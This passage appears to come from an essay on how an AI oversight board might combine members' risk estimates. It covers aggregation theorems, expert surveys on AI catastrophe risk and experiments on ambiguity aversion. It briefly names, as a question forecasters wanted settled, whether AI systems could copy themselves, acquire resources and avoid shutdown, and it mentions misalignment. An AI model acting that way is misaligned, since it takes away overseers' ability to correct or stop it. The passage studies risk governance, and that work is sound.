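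Members could address this by sharing their evidence, or at least their estimates, before the board combines them. In the urn example, if the two people hear each other's answers, each realizes that the other drew white and revises their probability to 100%, so the average is correct. Mongin suspects that more complicated cases could take many rounds of sharing. Sharing may also be difficult on an oversight board if the developer treats its test results as trade secrets.

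Pivato and Tchouante think part of the problem is that one theorem is used to settle both what the board should value, which is an ethical question, and what it should believe, which is a question about evidence. Their first theorem derives a weighted sum of the members' aims without restricting the board's belief, so the board could form its belief in whatever way suits the evidence. Their second theorem deals with beliefs separately, using only policies with two possible outcomes, where everyone ranks the outcomes in the same order. If each member has a single belief, the board's belief must again be a weighted average of the members' beliefs. A board that wanted to reach 2.4% from two estimates of 5% would have to reject the second theorem's condition too.

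### Averages and new evidence

Arithmetic averages also fit badly with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose everyone on the example board sees a test result that is 2.5 times as likely if the model is harmful as if it is safe. If the board applies Bayes' rule to its average of 11.5%, it gets 24.5% and holds the model back. If the members first revise their own estimates and the board then averages them, it gets 21.9% and requires safeguards. The board could therefore sincerely announce that it will hold the model back after such a result, then average its members' new estimates and require safeguards instead.

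Averaging log-odds avoids this problem. It gives about 15.1% in either order, because the test result multiplies every member's odds, and therefore the board's odds, by the same number.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves a general version for evidence that rules out some of the possible states. If the board's preferences must change as Bayes' rule requires, it has to combine beliefs by a weighted geometric average and aims by a weighted sum. The theorem also assumes that small changes in the members' preferences never cause a jump in the board's, and that the board is indifferent between two options whenever all members are indifferent between them and have identical beliefs. It doesn't cover the case of two states, so it doesn't show that 6.6% is the right figure for the example board.

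Dietrich applies the unanimity requirement only when everyone's beliefs are identical, because people can reach the same probability for conflicting reasons. Some may expect Brexit to harm the economy because they think government advisers correctly predicted it would, and others because they think the advisers wrongly denied it. Their agreement on the probability is no better founded than the agreement between the developer and the civil-society group on the public trial.

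Geometric averaging has its own weakness, because the result depends on how finely the board divides the states. If a board with only the developer and the civil-society group lists one harmful state, the geometric average of 1% and 30% is about 6.2%, and the board requires safeguards. But the board could instead list accidents and deliberate misuse separately, with the developer assigning 0.1% to accidents and 0.9% to misuse, and the group assigning 29% to accidents and 1% to misuse. The geometric average then puts the total probability of harm at only 3.1%, so the board allows release, although neither member has changed its total. The arithmetic average is 15.5% either way.

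Dietrich replies that arithmetic averages aren't stable in practice either, because people often change their estimates when they think about the possibilities in more detail. That weakens the case for the arithmetic average, but on a board that used geometric averages, whoever drew up the list of possible harms could still change the decision even if everyone's total estimate stayed the same.

### Where the weights come from

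All the averages for the example board give its members equal weight. The theorem of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler doesn't require this, and it allows the weights to change whenever the members' beliefs or aims do. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, derives equal weights from six conditions, one of which is that exchanging two members' preferences would make no difference to the board. Without that condition, the members' weights are still fixed and positive, but may differ. Equal weights are therefore appropriate if there is no good reason to trust one member more than another. They are harder to defend if the evaluator has tested the model extensively and the academic has only read a summary.

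Weights can also come from discussion. In *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism*, Billot and Qu (2022) have each person repeatedly replace her estimate with a weighted average of everyone's, with the weights reflecting how much confidence she has in each of them. Suppose the developer gives equal weight to its own estimate and the civil-society group's, while the group gives three quarters of the weight to its own. Their estimates converge to about 20.3%, with the group's initial estimate counting twice as much as the developer's. If the developer were the more stubborn one instead, with the same weights reversed, the estimates would converge to about 10.7%. This kind of discussion produces a single belief, but it gives a stubborn member more influence whether or not that member has better evidence.

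A more general result shows that consistency alone won't prevent one member from having all the weight. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, study rules under which the combined belief of two separate groups of experts is always a weighted average of the groups' own beliefs, where one group's weight may be zero. They prove that every such rule ranks the experts, with ties allowed, and gives each a fixed positive weight. For any group, the rule takes a weighted average of the highest-ranked members' beliefs and ignores everyone else.

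If all the experts have the same rank, this is ordinary weighted averaging. If one member of a board outranks the rest, the board simply adopts her belief. Belief dictatorship is thus compatible with their idea of rational aggregation. (The theorem needs at least three states, as well as enough experts with different beliefs and the same rank, but those experts don't all have to be on the board.)

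If the menu is fixed and there are no ties, the selection rule also works this way, and it ranks the developer first on the original menu. A board could instead rank its members by their past accuracy or the quality of their evidence. It might still adopt one member's belief, but it would have a reason to think that belief was correct.

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi also give a condition that rules out such a ranking. Replacing an expert with a very similar one must change the result only slightly. If the pool of possible experts includes every intermediate case between any two of them, all the experts must then have the same rank, and the rule can't ignore anyone. The selection rule violates this condition. If the defences are worth 32 in the harmful state, the board adopts the developer's 1% when the civil-society group's estimate is 29%. If the group's estimate rises to 31%, the board's belief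 jumps to 31%. The arithmetic average would rise by half a percentage point.

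## How far informed people disagree about AI risk

The example board's estimates are fictitious. Whether a real board would have a shared belief depends on whether the ranges around informed people's best estimates overlap, so the best estimates alone aren't enough to tell. Policy preferences aren't enough either, since someone with little to gain from a release may oppose it for that reason alone.

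### Recent surveys and panels

The most widely quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked people who had published at leading AI venues how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The organisers repeated the survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists those results as forthcoming. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still uses the 2023 answers, which range from 0% to 100%.

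Some of this spread may come from the format of the question. Grace and colleagues found large framing effects in their own survey and cite an extreme case from the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict events. Members of the public gave a median of 5% for extinction when asked for a percentage, but a figure hundreds of thousands of times lower when asked for odds in the form "1 in X". Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a self-selected audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median between 40% and 60% on nearly the same question the AI researchers answered.

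Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts from academia, industry, government and civil society between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic harm, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If organisations took no further precautions, the mean probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic precautions, both fell to about 12%.

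Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel give much lower figures. The panel's 339 members include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In May and June 2026, the institute asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within a five-year period. Their median estimates were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026).

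Saeri's experts seem about seventy times as worried about 2030 as the panel, but a million deaths is a far lower threshold than 10% of humanity. The panel also answered a question closer to the one put to Saeri's experts, about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives roughly 16% by 2031, not far from the 21% given by Saeri's experts. The two groups may still disagree, since 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million, but most of the seventyfold gap probably comes from the difference between the questions.

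| Study | Who answered | Outcome | Central estimate | What each person gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 5% | One probability |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 AI-risk experts, each rating only familiar risks | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by 2030 | Mean 21.5% | One probability for each level of harm |
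| Forecasting Research Institute, mid-2026 | Expert panel | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 5% | One probability |
| Forecasting Research Institute, mid-2026 | Expert panel | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Median 62% | One probability |

### Sceptics and concerned forecasters

The institute has also tested whether argument reduces disagreement. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Rose Hadshar describes, 169 forecasters worked through four stages between June and October. Some were experts, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

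In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate over AI risk. The concerned participants were all experts, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. The experts spent a median of 31 hours, and the superforecasters 80, reading each other's material and taking part in moderated discussions. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard.

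The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information could not explain the gap, because so much exposure to opposing views would then have moved people further. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning the answer to the most useful question would close only about 1 percentage point of a gap of about 20.

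The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity, including large falls in population or well-being, within a thousand years. Their disagreement seems to come from different views on how fast AI will change the world and how much proof an unprecedented claim needs. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), the published version of the study, presents it as a test of the limits of this kind of collaboration.

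Familiarity with the arguments may still partly explain the wider disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety concepts were the least concerned, and Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates. Neither finding shows that learning about the risks makes people worry, since worried people are more likely to read about them. The sceptics in the collaboration read a great deal without becoming much more worried.

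This limits what an oversight board's members can achieve by sharing evidence before they combine their estimates. Sharing helps if the evaluator has seen a test result that the academic hasn't, but much less if both have read the same report and disagree about what they can conclude from that kind of report.

### Estimates and ranges

None of these studies asked people for the range of probabilities they find plausible. Murphy and colleagues came closest by asking for quartiles as well as a median on some questions. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030 and gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. Across all the questions that asked for quartiles, 49% of the variation came from each person's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between people.

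Each expert is about as uncertain as the group is divided, but this doesn't show that their belief sets overlap a good deal. The quartiles measure risk under a single belief and leave out ambiguity. An expert who gives a 25% chance that fewer than 9% of work hours will involve AI has not said whether that 25% could just as well be 10% or 40%. The 100 points that Saeri's experts divided among levels of harm have the same limitation.

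The panel's conditional forecasts offer an indirect clue. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. An expert who can assign probabilities to the two scenarios, and to those in between, has a single overall figure. One who can't would have a belief set that stretches at least from 2% to 10%, a fivefold range. (This treats the medians as one person's answers, which they needn't be.)

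A fivefold range would be too narrow to cover both the sceptics' estimate and the concerned forecasters'. Centred proportionally on the sceptics' 0.12%, it would end at about 0.27%, while centred on the concerned group's 20%, it would start at about 9%. The proportional midpoint between the two estimates is about 1.5%. To agree on that figure, the sceptics would have to multiply their estimate by roughly 13 and the concerned group would have to divide theirs by the same factor.

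Mudekereza's entropy balls give a different result. With equal radii, the balls around 0.12% and 20% meet at about 7.8%, and the radius required is only 0.075, compared with 0.10 for the developer and the civil-society group in the example. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because the concerned group would have to find plausible a figure about two and a half times lower than its own, and the sceptics one 65 times higher. A sceptic might reasonably deny that equal radii represent equal confidence here.

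Language models' risk estimates vary much less than people's. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. Giving the models more room to reason barely changed their estimates but widened their uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that a model matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark, and it now publishes catastrophe forecasts from leading models. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 from the four models it used in September ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

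The models have learned from much of the same text, so agreement among their forecasts may count for less than the same agreement among people with independent evidence. The four models that the institute used in September also all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose releases the board might have to judge. A board might still be tempted to use such forecasts to narrow its members' ranges. Under a rule that requires a shared belief, narrow ranges have more influence than wide ones, so the forecasts could give a developer a second way to influence the board's decision.

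### Disagreement over aims

Some surveys that seem to measure beliefs about risk partly measure aims. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. Two experts could agree on the probability of catastrophe but differ on how much risk they would tolerate, or the reverse. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This policy preference depends on what people think they would lose by waiting as well as on how dangerous they think AI is.

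AI researchers' aims differ by employer. University College London surveyed AI researchers on whether companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25% of those working in the AI industry agreed, compared with 20% of the British public, while academics were even more likely than the public to want companies to get explicit permission first. The difference between 25% and 20% is small, and the question has little to do with catastrophe, but the results suggest that a developer and an academic who agreed about every risk could still want different rules.

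Developers' conduct is also a poor guide to their beliefs. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given estimates of about 10% to 25% in interviews while their companies continue to develop AI at full speed. They may not believe their own figures, they may care less than others about the harm, or they may think that a rival would take their place if they stopped. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies described a "real risk" that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, and intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone.

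### Whether developers are less worried

Public estimates of extreme outcomes from AI in general point against the example board's assumption that the developer has the lowest estimate, though that assumption may seem obvious for a company with something to sell. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports a figure of at least 10% from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The Forecasting Research Institute cites a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a chance of extinction, though he described it more broadly as the chance that things would go really badly.

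Outsiders' typical figures are lower. The median was 5% both among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 and in the panel's forecast of a catastrophe by 2100. On the prediction platform Metaculus, the mean forecast for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was also 5% in March 2026, and AI accounted for about 3 of those percentage points. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that they largely are not, drawing on the London survey of more than 4,000 researchers.

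Shendruk objects that such probabilities sound scientific but have no data behind them. This is a fair criticism of treating 10% as a measurement. It would justify a wide range around that figure, and also around a reassuring one like 0.1%.

Another weakness of comparing insiders with outsiders is that employees who publicly state a probability of extinction are unlikely to be typical of their companies. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for years, has put the risk below 0.01%. Better evidence comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven then working at leading AI companies and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics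 were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so this sample may also favour those with strong views.

Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely statistically significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Their sample is larger and more carefully chosen, but they asked about AI's progress and adoption, and people may agree about those while disagreeing about the danger. Together, these studies give no reason to think that developers' staff are less worried about AI in general than other informed people, and some reason to think that those who work on safety are more worried.

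A board would ask the narrower question of how likely one release is to do serious harm. Someone who expects a 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years, spread evenly over 100 major releases, would put the risk from each release at about 0.1%. The developer could therefore be more worried about AI than anyone else on the board and still give the lowest risk estimate for its own model. No survey has compared how developers, government evaluators and outside researchers rate the risk from the same release.

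Their published statements are also hard to compare. Developers tend to use grades when they assess their own models. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage called the risk very low but not negligible, and OpenAI's safety framework assigns capability levels such as "High" and "Critical". Government institutes mostly publish test results, which can't be turned into a probability of harm without assumptions about who will use the model and how. Outside experts sometimes avoid numbers too. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has worked for the US government's AI institute, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

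On the example board, a "low" risk grade could mean the developer's estimate of 1%, at which release is the best policy, or the evaluator's 5%, at which safeguards are the best policy. Two members could therefore both grade the risk "low" without noticing that they disagree about the decision. They could also grade the risk differently based on the same evidence, much as METR, an independent evaluator, disputed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

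### Overlap on near-term misuse

Members of a real board would probably share some beliefs about misuse over the next few years. Experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about extinction, but they gave similar median probabilities for an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts put it at 62% and superforecasters at 70%, compared with 35% for the general public.

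Cybercrime is the easiest case because past losses are on record. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI for 2025. For 2031, the panel's median expert forecasts $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. These differences are large, but people who disagree can check the new figures every year and adjust. Saeri and colleagues also note that estimates can draw partly on past cybercrime, whereas there is no such record for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

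The risk of biological misuse is harder to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell back to about 0.4% if strong safeguards were also in place. The estimate therefore depends heavily on facts that tests of a model could establish, and a board could investigate those before choosing among its members' beliefs.

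Still, the numbers could be wrong even if everyone agreed on them. Most of these experts expected AI to reach that level on the test only after 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the study appeared. Every member of a board could have shared that mistaken belief, and fear of misspecification is meant to cover this kind of error.

### Overlap on long-run catastrophe

Whether a board shares a belief about extinction or a permanent loss of control depends on who sits on it. In the 2023 survey, half of the researchers put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 5% or less, and at least 38% put it at 10% or more. If these proportions hold for a single question, a board of four researchers drawn at random would include someone from each group about four times out of five. This disagreement might be manageable, because someone at 5% and someone at 10% need only modest doubts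 about their own estimates to share a belief.

A board with one of the sceptics and one of the concerned forecasters would be in a much worse position. Under Danan and colleagues' intersection result, a single member confident in an estimate of 0.12% or 20% could leave the board without a shared belief, however closely the others agree. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, even after three rounds of reading each other's reasons.

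Such a board could still agree about the near term. The panel's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. A sceptic might accept a figure in that range while rejecting 20% for the century. But a release can have effects that last well beyond five years, particularly if the developer publishes the model's weights. If the board's charter covered only harms in the next few years, its members might agree only because the charter excluded the outcomes they disagree about most.

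## How groups and officials respond to ambiguity

Mudekereza assumes that the planner dislikes ambiguity and fears misspecification. Experiments are needed to test whether the members of a real board share these attitudes, and whether talking or voting makes a group more or less cautious than the people in it.

### Climate policymakers and Ellsberg's urns

Most experiments on ambiguity use students. For *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti interviewed 80 participants from 49 countries at the UN climate conference in Paris in December 2015. These included 43 negotiators, 19 representatives of non-governmental organisations, 10 researchers and 4 people from the private sector, a mix somewhat like that of an AI oversight board. Participants bet on the colour of a ball, with €50 for a correct guess, although only one in 50 would play for real money. Berger and Bosetti ran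 the same bets with 189 university students.

In every choice, participants compared an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls with one of three other urns. The first was Ellsberg's, with 100 balls in an unknown mixture. For the second, one expert said that all the balls were red and another said that all were black. For the third, a fair coin toss would decide whether all the balls were red or all were black. Participants picked their own colour and could say they were indifferent between the urns.

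| Alternative to the known urn | Participants | Avoided it | Indifferent | Preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown mixture | Policymakers | 57.5% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Unknown mixture | Students | 70.4% | 20.6% | 9.0% |
| Conflicting experts | Policymakers | 51.2% | 28.8% | 20.0% |
| Conflicting experts | Students | 62.4% | 31.2% | 6.3% |
| Coin toss | Policymakers | 30.0% | 51.2% | 18.8% |
| Coin toss | Students | 17.5% | 70.9% | 11.6% |

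The coin-toss urn tests whether people avoid ambiguity only because they are bad at probability. It offers even odds, so someone who calculates correctly has no reason to avoid it. Of the 46 policymakers who avoided the unknown mixture, 22 were indifferent to the coin toss, so poor arithmetic can't explain those 22 policymakers' aversion. The policymakers' countries and quantitative skills affected their response to the coin toss but not to ambiguity.

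The policymakers were therefore ambiguity-averse on the whole, but not by a wide margin. If we picked four people like them at random to form a board, at least three would be ambiguity-averse only about 43% of the time, and all four about 11% of the time. Averse members would still outnumber ambiguity seekers on about 79% of such boards, and much would depend on how the indifferent members voted.

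### What people pay to avoid ambiguity

A person who avoids an urn may dislike it strongly or only slightly. To measure how strong the dislike is, Aydogan and colleagues asked 125 students what sure amount they would accept instead of a €20 bet on each of the study's card decks. On average, the students gave up 8.4% of the expected payoff to avoid ambiguity and another 5.3% to avoid misspecification. About a fifth treated all the decks alike, as expected-value reasoning implies.

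These amounts are far smaller than the worst-case rule predicts. In one version, the share of black cards was either 0% or 100%, so the worst case for a bet on either colour was €0. A student who followed the rule would have given up the whole expected payoff of €10 to avoid the ambiguity, but the students gave up €1.11. In another version, the share was either 25% or 75%. The rule predicts that students would give up €5 in that version, but they gave up €0.50.

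In both versions, the students paid about a tenth of what the worst-case rule implies. If they were otherwise indifferent to risk, this corresponds to a weight of about 0.55 on the worst case under the rule that weighs the lowest expected value against the highest, where 0.5 would be neutral. With that weight, the example board would treat harm as about 17% likely and, choosing from the original menu, would require safeguards. Under the strict worst-case rule, it would hold the model back.

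A €20 bet is a poor guide to how people would treat a possible catastrophe, but Aydogan and colleagues repeated the experiment with stakes ten times as high, using 84 professionals at an international congress of actuaries. The actuaries gave up 13.1% of the expected payoff to avoid ambiguity and misspecification together, compared with 10.5% for the students. The increase is modest, though only one actuary in ten was paid. In an online version with 740 people, the figure was 11.2%.

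The actuaries' choices also help rule out confusion as an explanation. On average, they did not dislike bets with known odds just because the bets had two stages, although many students did. Yet they were about as averse to ambiguity and misspecification as the students were, so expertise in probability would probably not remove this aversion from a board.

The evidence on misspecification fits the robust criterion less well. When the share of black cards was 0% or 100%, the students paid another €0.50 to avoid a deck that might have some other share. Under both the worst-case rule and the robust criterion, they should have paid nothing extra, because a bet on the original deck already has a worst case of €0. The more general rules that Maselli describes can explain the extra payment, because they don't always assume the worst about ambiguity. People therefore seem to have the fear that Mudekereza's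 theory describes, but their behaviour doesn't follow its formula.

### Experts who contradict each other

Advice can be uncertain in two ways. The developer and the evaluator might both say the probability of harm is between 1% and 5%, or one might say exactly 1% and the other exactly 5%. The psychologist Michael Smithson proposed in 1999 that people dislike the second situation more, and called this *conflict aversion*. In 2007, Laure Cabantous tested the idea on 78 French actuaries. They charged more to insure a risk when its probability was ambiguous, and the most when the ambiguity came from disagreement between experts rather than from an imprecise estimate.

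Berger and Bosetti's participants, by contrast, avoided the urn with conflicting experts slightly less often than the urn with an unknown mixture. The comparison is indirect, because they never had to choose between those two urns. The experts were also unusually extreme, each certain of an opposite answer. The instructions described both experts as experienced, with excellent track records, but some participants may have ignored them and treated the contents as unknown.

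The bets also differ in whether the bettor can choose a side, which matters for a board. A person who bets on an urn can choose either colour, so there is always an expert whose estimate favours her bet. An insurer can only take the side that loses money if the higher estimate is right. The example board is in the insurer's position with its original menu of policies, none of which does better if the model turns out to be harmful.

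A board that dislikes conflict might settle on a single coherent account of the risk, perhaps the developer's. The urn with conflicting experts allows a rough test of this. A policymaker who adopted one expert's belief, for instance that all the balls were red, would bet on red, expect to win for certain, and prefer this urn to the one with even odds. A planner who follows the selection rule, adopting whichever belief makes the best available policy look most valuable, would do the same. This holds however much the planner fears misspecification, because every alternative is infinitely far from a belief that rules out black balls.

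Only 20% of the policymakers and 6% of the students preferred that urn. Another 29% of the policymakers and 31% of the students were indifferent, as someone who averaged the two experts would be. The largest share of both groups avoided the urn. These people were choosing for themselves, and Mudekereza presents the rule as a way to plan for society, not as a description of behaviour. Even so, I take the result as evidence against the idea that officials who face contradictory experts will naturally adopt the more convenient view.

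Cabantous's actuaries did not side with the reassuring expert either, since they did not lower their premiums. Where an insurer can raise its premium, a board can require stricter safeguards or hold a model back. Once members have shared their estimates, a dislike of conflicting estimates could therefore work against the developer.

It might help the developer at an earlier stage. If the chair pressed the members to agree on a statement before the board met, they could remove the visible conflict by agreeing on a wide range, such as 1% to 30%, or by leaving out whoever was furthest from the rest. Under the worst-case rule, the wide range would not change the board's decision, but leaving out the civil-society group would lead the board to require safeguards instead of holding the model back.

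### Whether discussion makes people neutral

One argument against avoiding Ellsberg's urn is that a person can toss a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black. The chance of winning is then exactly 50% whatever the mixture, the same as with the known urn. Someone in a group may think of this, or something similar, and convince the others. *An examination of ambiguity aversion* (2007), a study of people deciding in pairs, suggests that pairs might be less averse because face-to-face discussion might lead both people to see that one side of the bet must offer at least even odds, and because they could share any blame. The pairs nevertheless remained ambiguity-averse.

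Keck, Diecidue and Budescu (2014), in *Group decisions under ambiguity*, found a clearer effect. Participants decided alone, alone after a discussion with two others, and in groups of three. Both the groups and the individuals who had talked made more ambiguity-neutral choices than people who had not. Ambiguity aversion and ambiguity seeking both became less common, which suggests that participants persuaded each other rather than just becoming bolder.

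The effect of discussion may depend on why people are talking. *Collective choices under ambiguity* (2017) describes an experiment by Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin in which talking to another participant made more people neutral towards ambiguity, but only if participants earned money for persuading each other. Most of those who became neutral had been ambiguity-seeking or inconsistent, and fewer had been ambiguity-averse. If a board's discussions worked the same way, they would reduce bold or inconsistent judgements more than cautious ones.

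Brunette, Cabantous and Couture (2015), in *Are individuals more risk and ambiguity averse in a group environment*, seem to contradict these results. According to the abstract, people tended to be more ambiguity-averse in groups. The researchers had 60 students in Nancy make ten choices between a bet with known odds and an ambiguous one, both alone and in a group of three. Some students chose alone first, and others chose alone last. The students could not talk, but they saw each other's choices. Half were in groups that decided by majority, and the other half were in groups that had up to five rounds to reach a unanimous decision.

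The averages, however, suggest less ambiguity aversion in groups. An ambiguity-neutral person would choose the known odds five times out of ten. Under majority rule, the students did so 6.10 times alone and 5.63 times in a group, and under unanimity 5.37 times alone and 5.20 times in a group. Neither fall is statistically significant. The share of ambiguity-averse students rose from 43.3% to 46.6%, but that is a difference of only two people. In a regression, students in groups also became more averse as the payoff from the known bet increased. Together, these results are weak evidence for an effect in either direction. They concern silent groups, so they don't conflict with what Keck and colleagues found about discussion.

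Being responsible for other people seems to make people more cautious. *Collective choices under ambiguity* also reports its own experiment, in which groups of three chose between a 45% chance of a prize and an ambiguous chance. Either the majority decided, or a random draw gave the decision to one or two members. Most people's attitudes stayed the same throughout, but responsibility for the others tended to increase ambiguity aversion. Earlier experiments cited by Brunette and colleagues found a similar effect when people feared that others would judge them. Members of an oversight board decide on behalf of the public and can expect criticism if a release goes wrong, so these pressures might offset any effect of discussion.

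Discussion may also have less effect on an AI board than in the laboratory. *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2016) separated the effect of discussion from that of the voting rule. Discussion changed decisions on tasks with a demonstrably right answer, always for the better, but not on matters of judgement. The coin-toss argument comes close to demonstrating an answer to Ellsberg's problem, but no similar argument works for the example board's original menu, because a coin toss between release and safeguards would not protect the board against a high probability of harm.

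### How cautious members can make a bold board

Baillon and colleagues found that, on matters of judgement, only the voting rule changed the groups' decisions. The voting rule can make a board's attitude to ambiguity differ from its members' attitudes. Suppose the members of the example board have the ranges of beliefs used earlier (0.5–3% for the developer, 2–10% for the evaluator, 2–25% for the academic and 10–50% for the civil-society group). Suppose also that each votes by the worst-case rule, judging the policies by the top of her own range.

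| Member | Probability used | Release | Release with safeguards | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 3% | **6.70** | 5.22 | 0 |
| Government evaluator | 10% | −1.00 | **3.40** | 0 |
| Academic | 25% | −17.50 | −0.50 | **0** |
| Civil-society group | 50% | −45.00 | −7.00 | **0** |

Safeguards won 3 to 1 when everyone voted by their best estimates, but now they tie with holding at 2 to 2. If the chair breaks the tie in favour of safeguards, four ambiguity-averse members will have allowed a release that a board applying the worst-case rule to all their beliefs would refuse. This can happen because the vote counts how many members are worried and ignores how bad the worst case is.

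A board can also look ambiguity-averse when none of its members are. Suppose each member has a single estimate and no ambiguity aversion, but the board's charter requires everyone's consent for any release. The civil-society group expects to lose from both kinds of release, so the board holds the model back, as it would under the worst-case rule, but entirely because of its charter.

Members may also behave differently when the outcome depends on what others do. In *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues studied a game in which a group succeeds only if its members contribute enough in total. People following the worst-case rule would contribute more when the odds were ambiguous than when they were known, but ambiguity had no effect on average contributions in a representative sample of 1,500 people in Spain. Contributing to a joint project differs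 from approving a risky product, but the result is another reason not to rely on the worst-case rule to predict a group's behaviour.

Appointing cautious people would therefore not be enough to make a board behave like Mudekereza's planner. The board's rules would have to require it to follow the robust criterion.

### Members who prefer to abstain

Ambiguity aversion can also keep members from voting. In 2006, Paolo Ghirardato and Jonathan Katz showed why someone might abstain even when voting is no burden. Suppose a board must either release a model or hold it back, and a member cares only about making the right choice. She puts the probability that the model is safe between 35% and 65%. If she casts the deciding vote for release, she may have only a 35% chance of being right, and the same is true if she votes to hold. If she abstains and a coin breaks the tie, her chance of being right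 is 50% whether or not the model is safe, so she abstains under the worst-case rule.

Ambiguity aversion can waste information that board members hold. Condorcet argued that a majority vote combines what voters know. If each member runs an independent test that is right 60% of the time and votes according to the result, a board of five is right about 68% of the time and a board of 101 about 98%. Andrew Ellis showed in 2012 that ambiguity aversion can eliminate this gain in accuracy.

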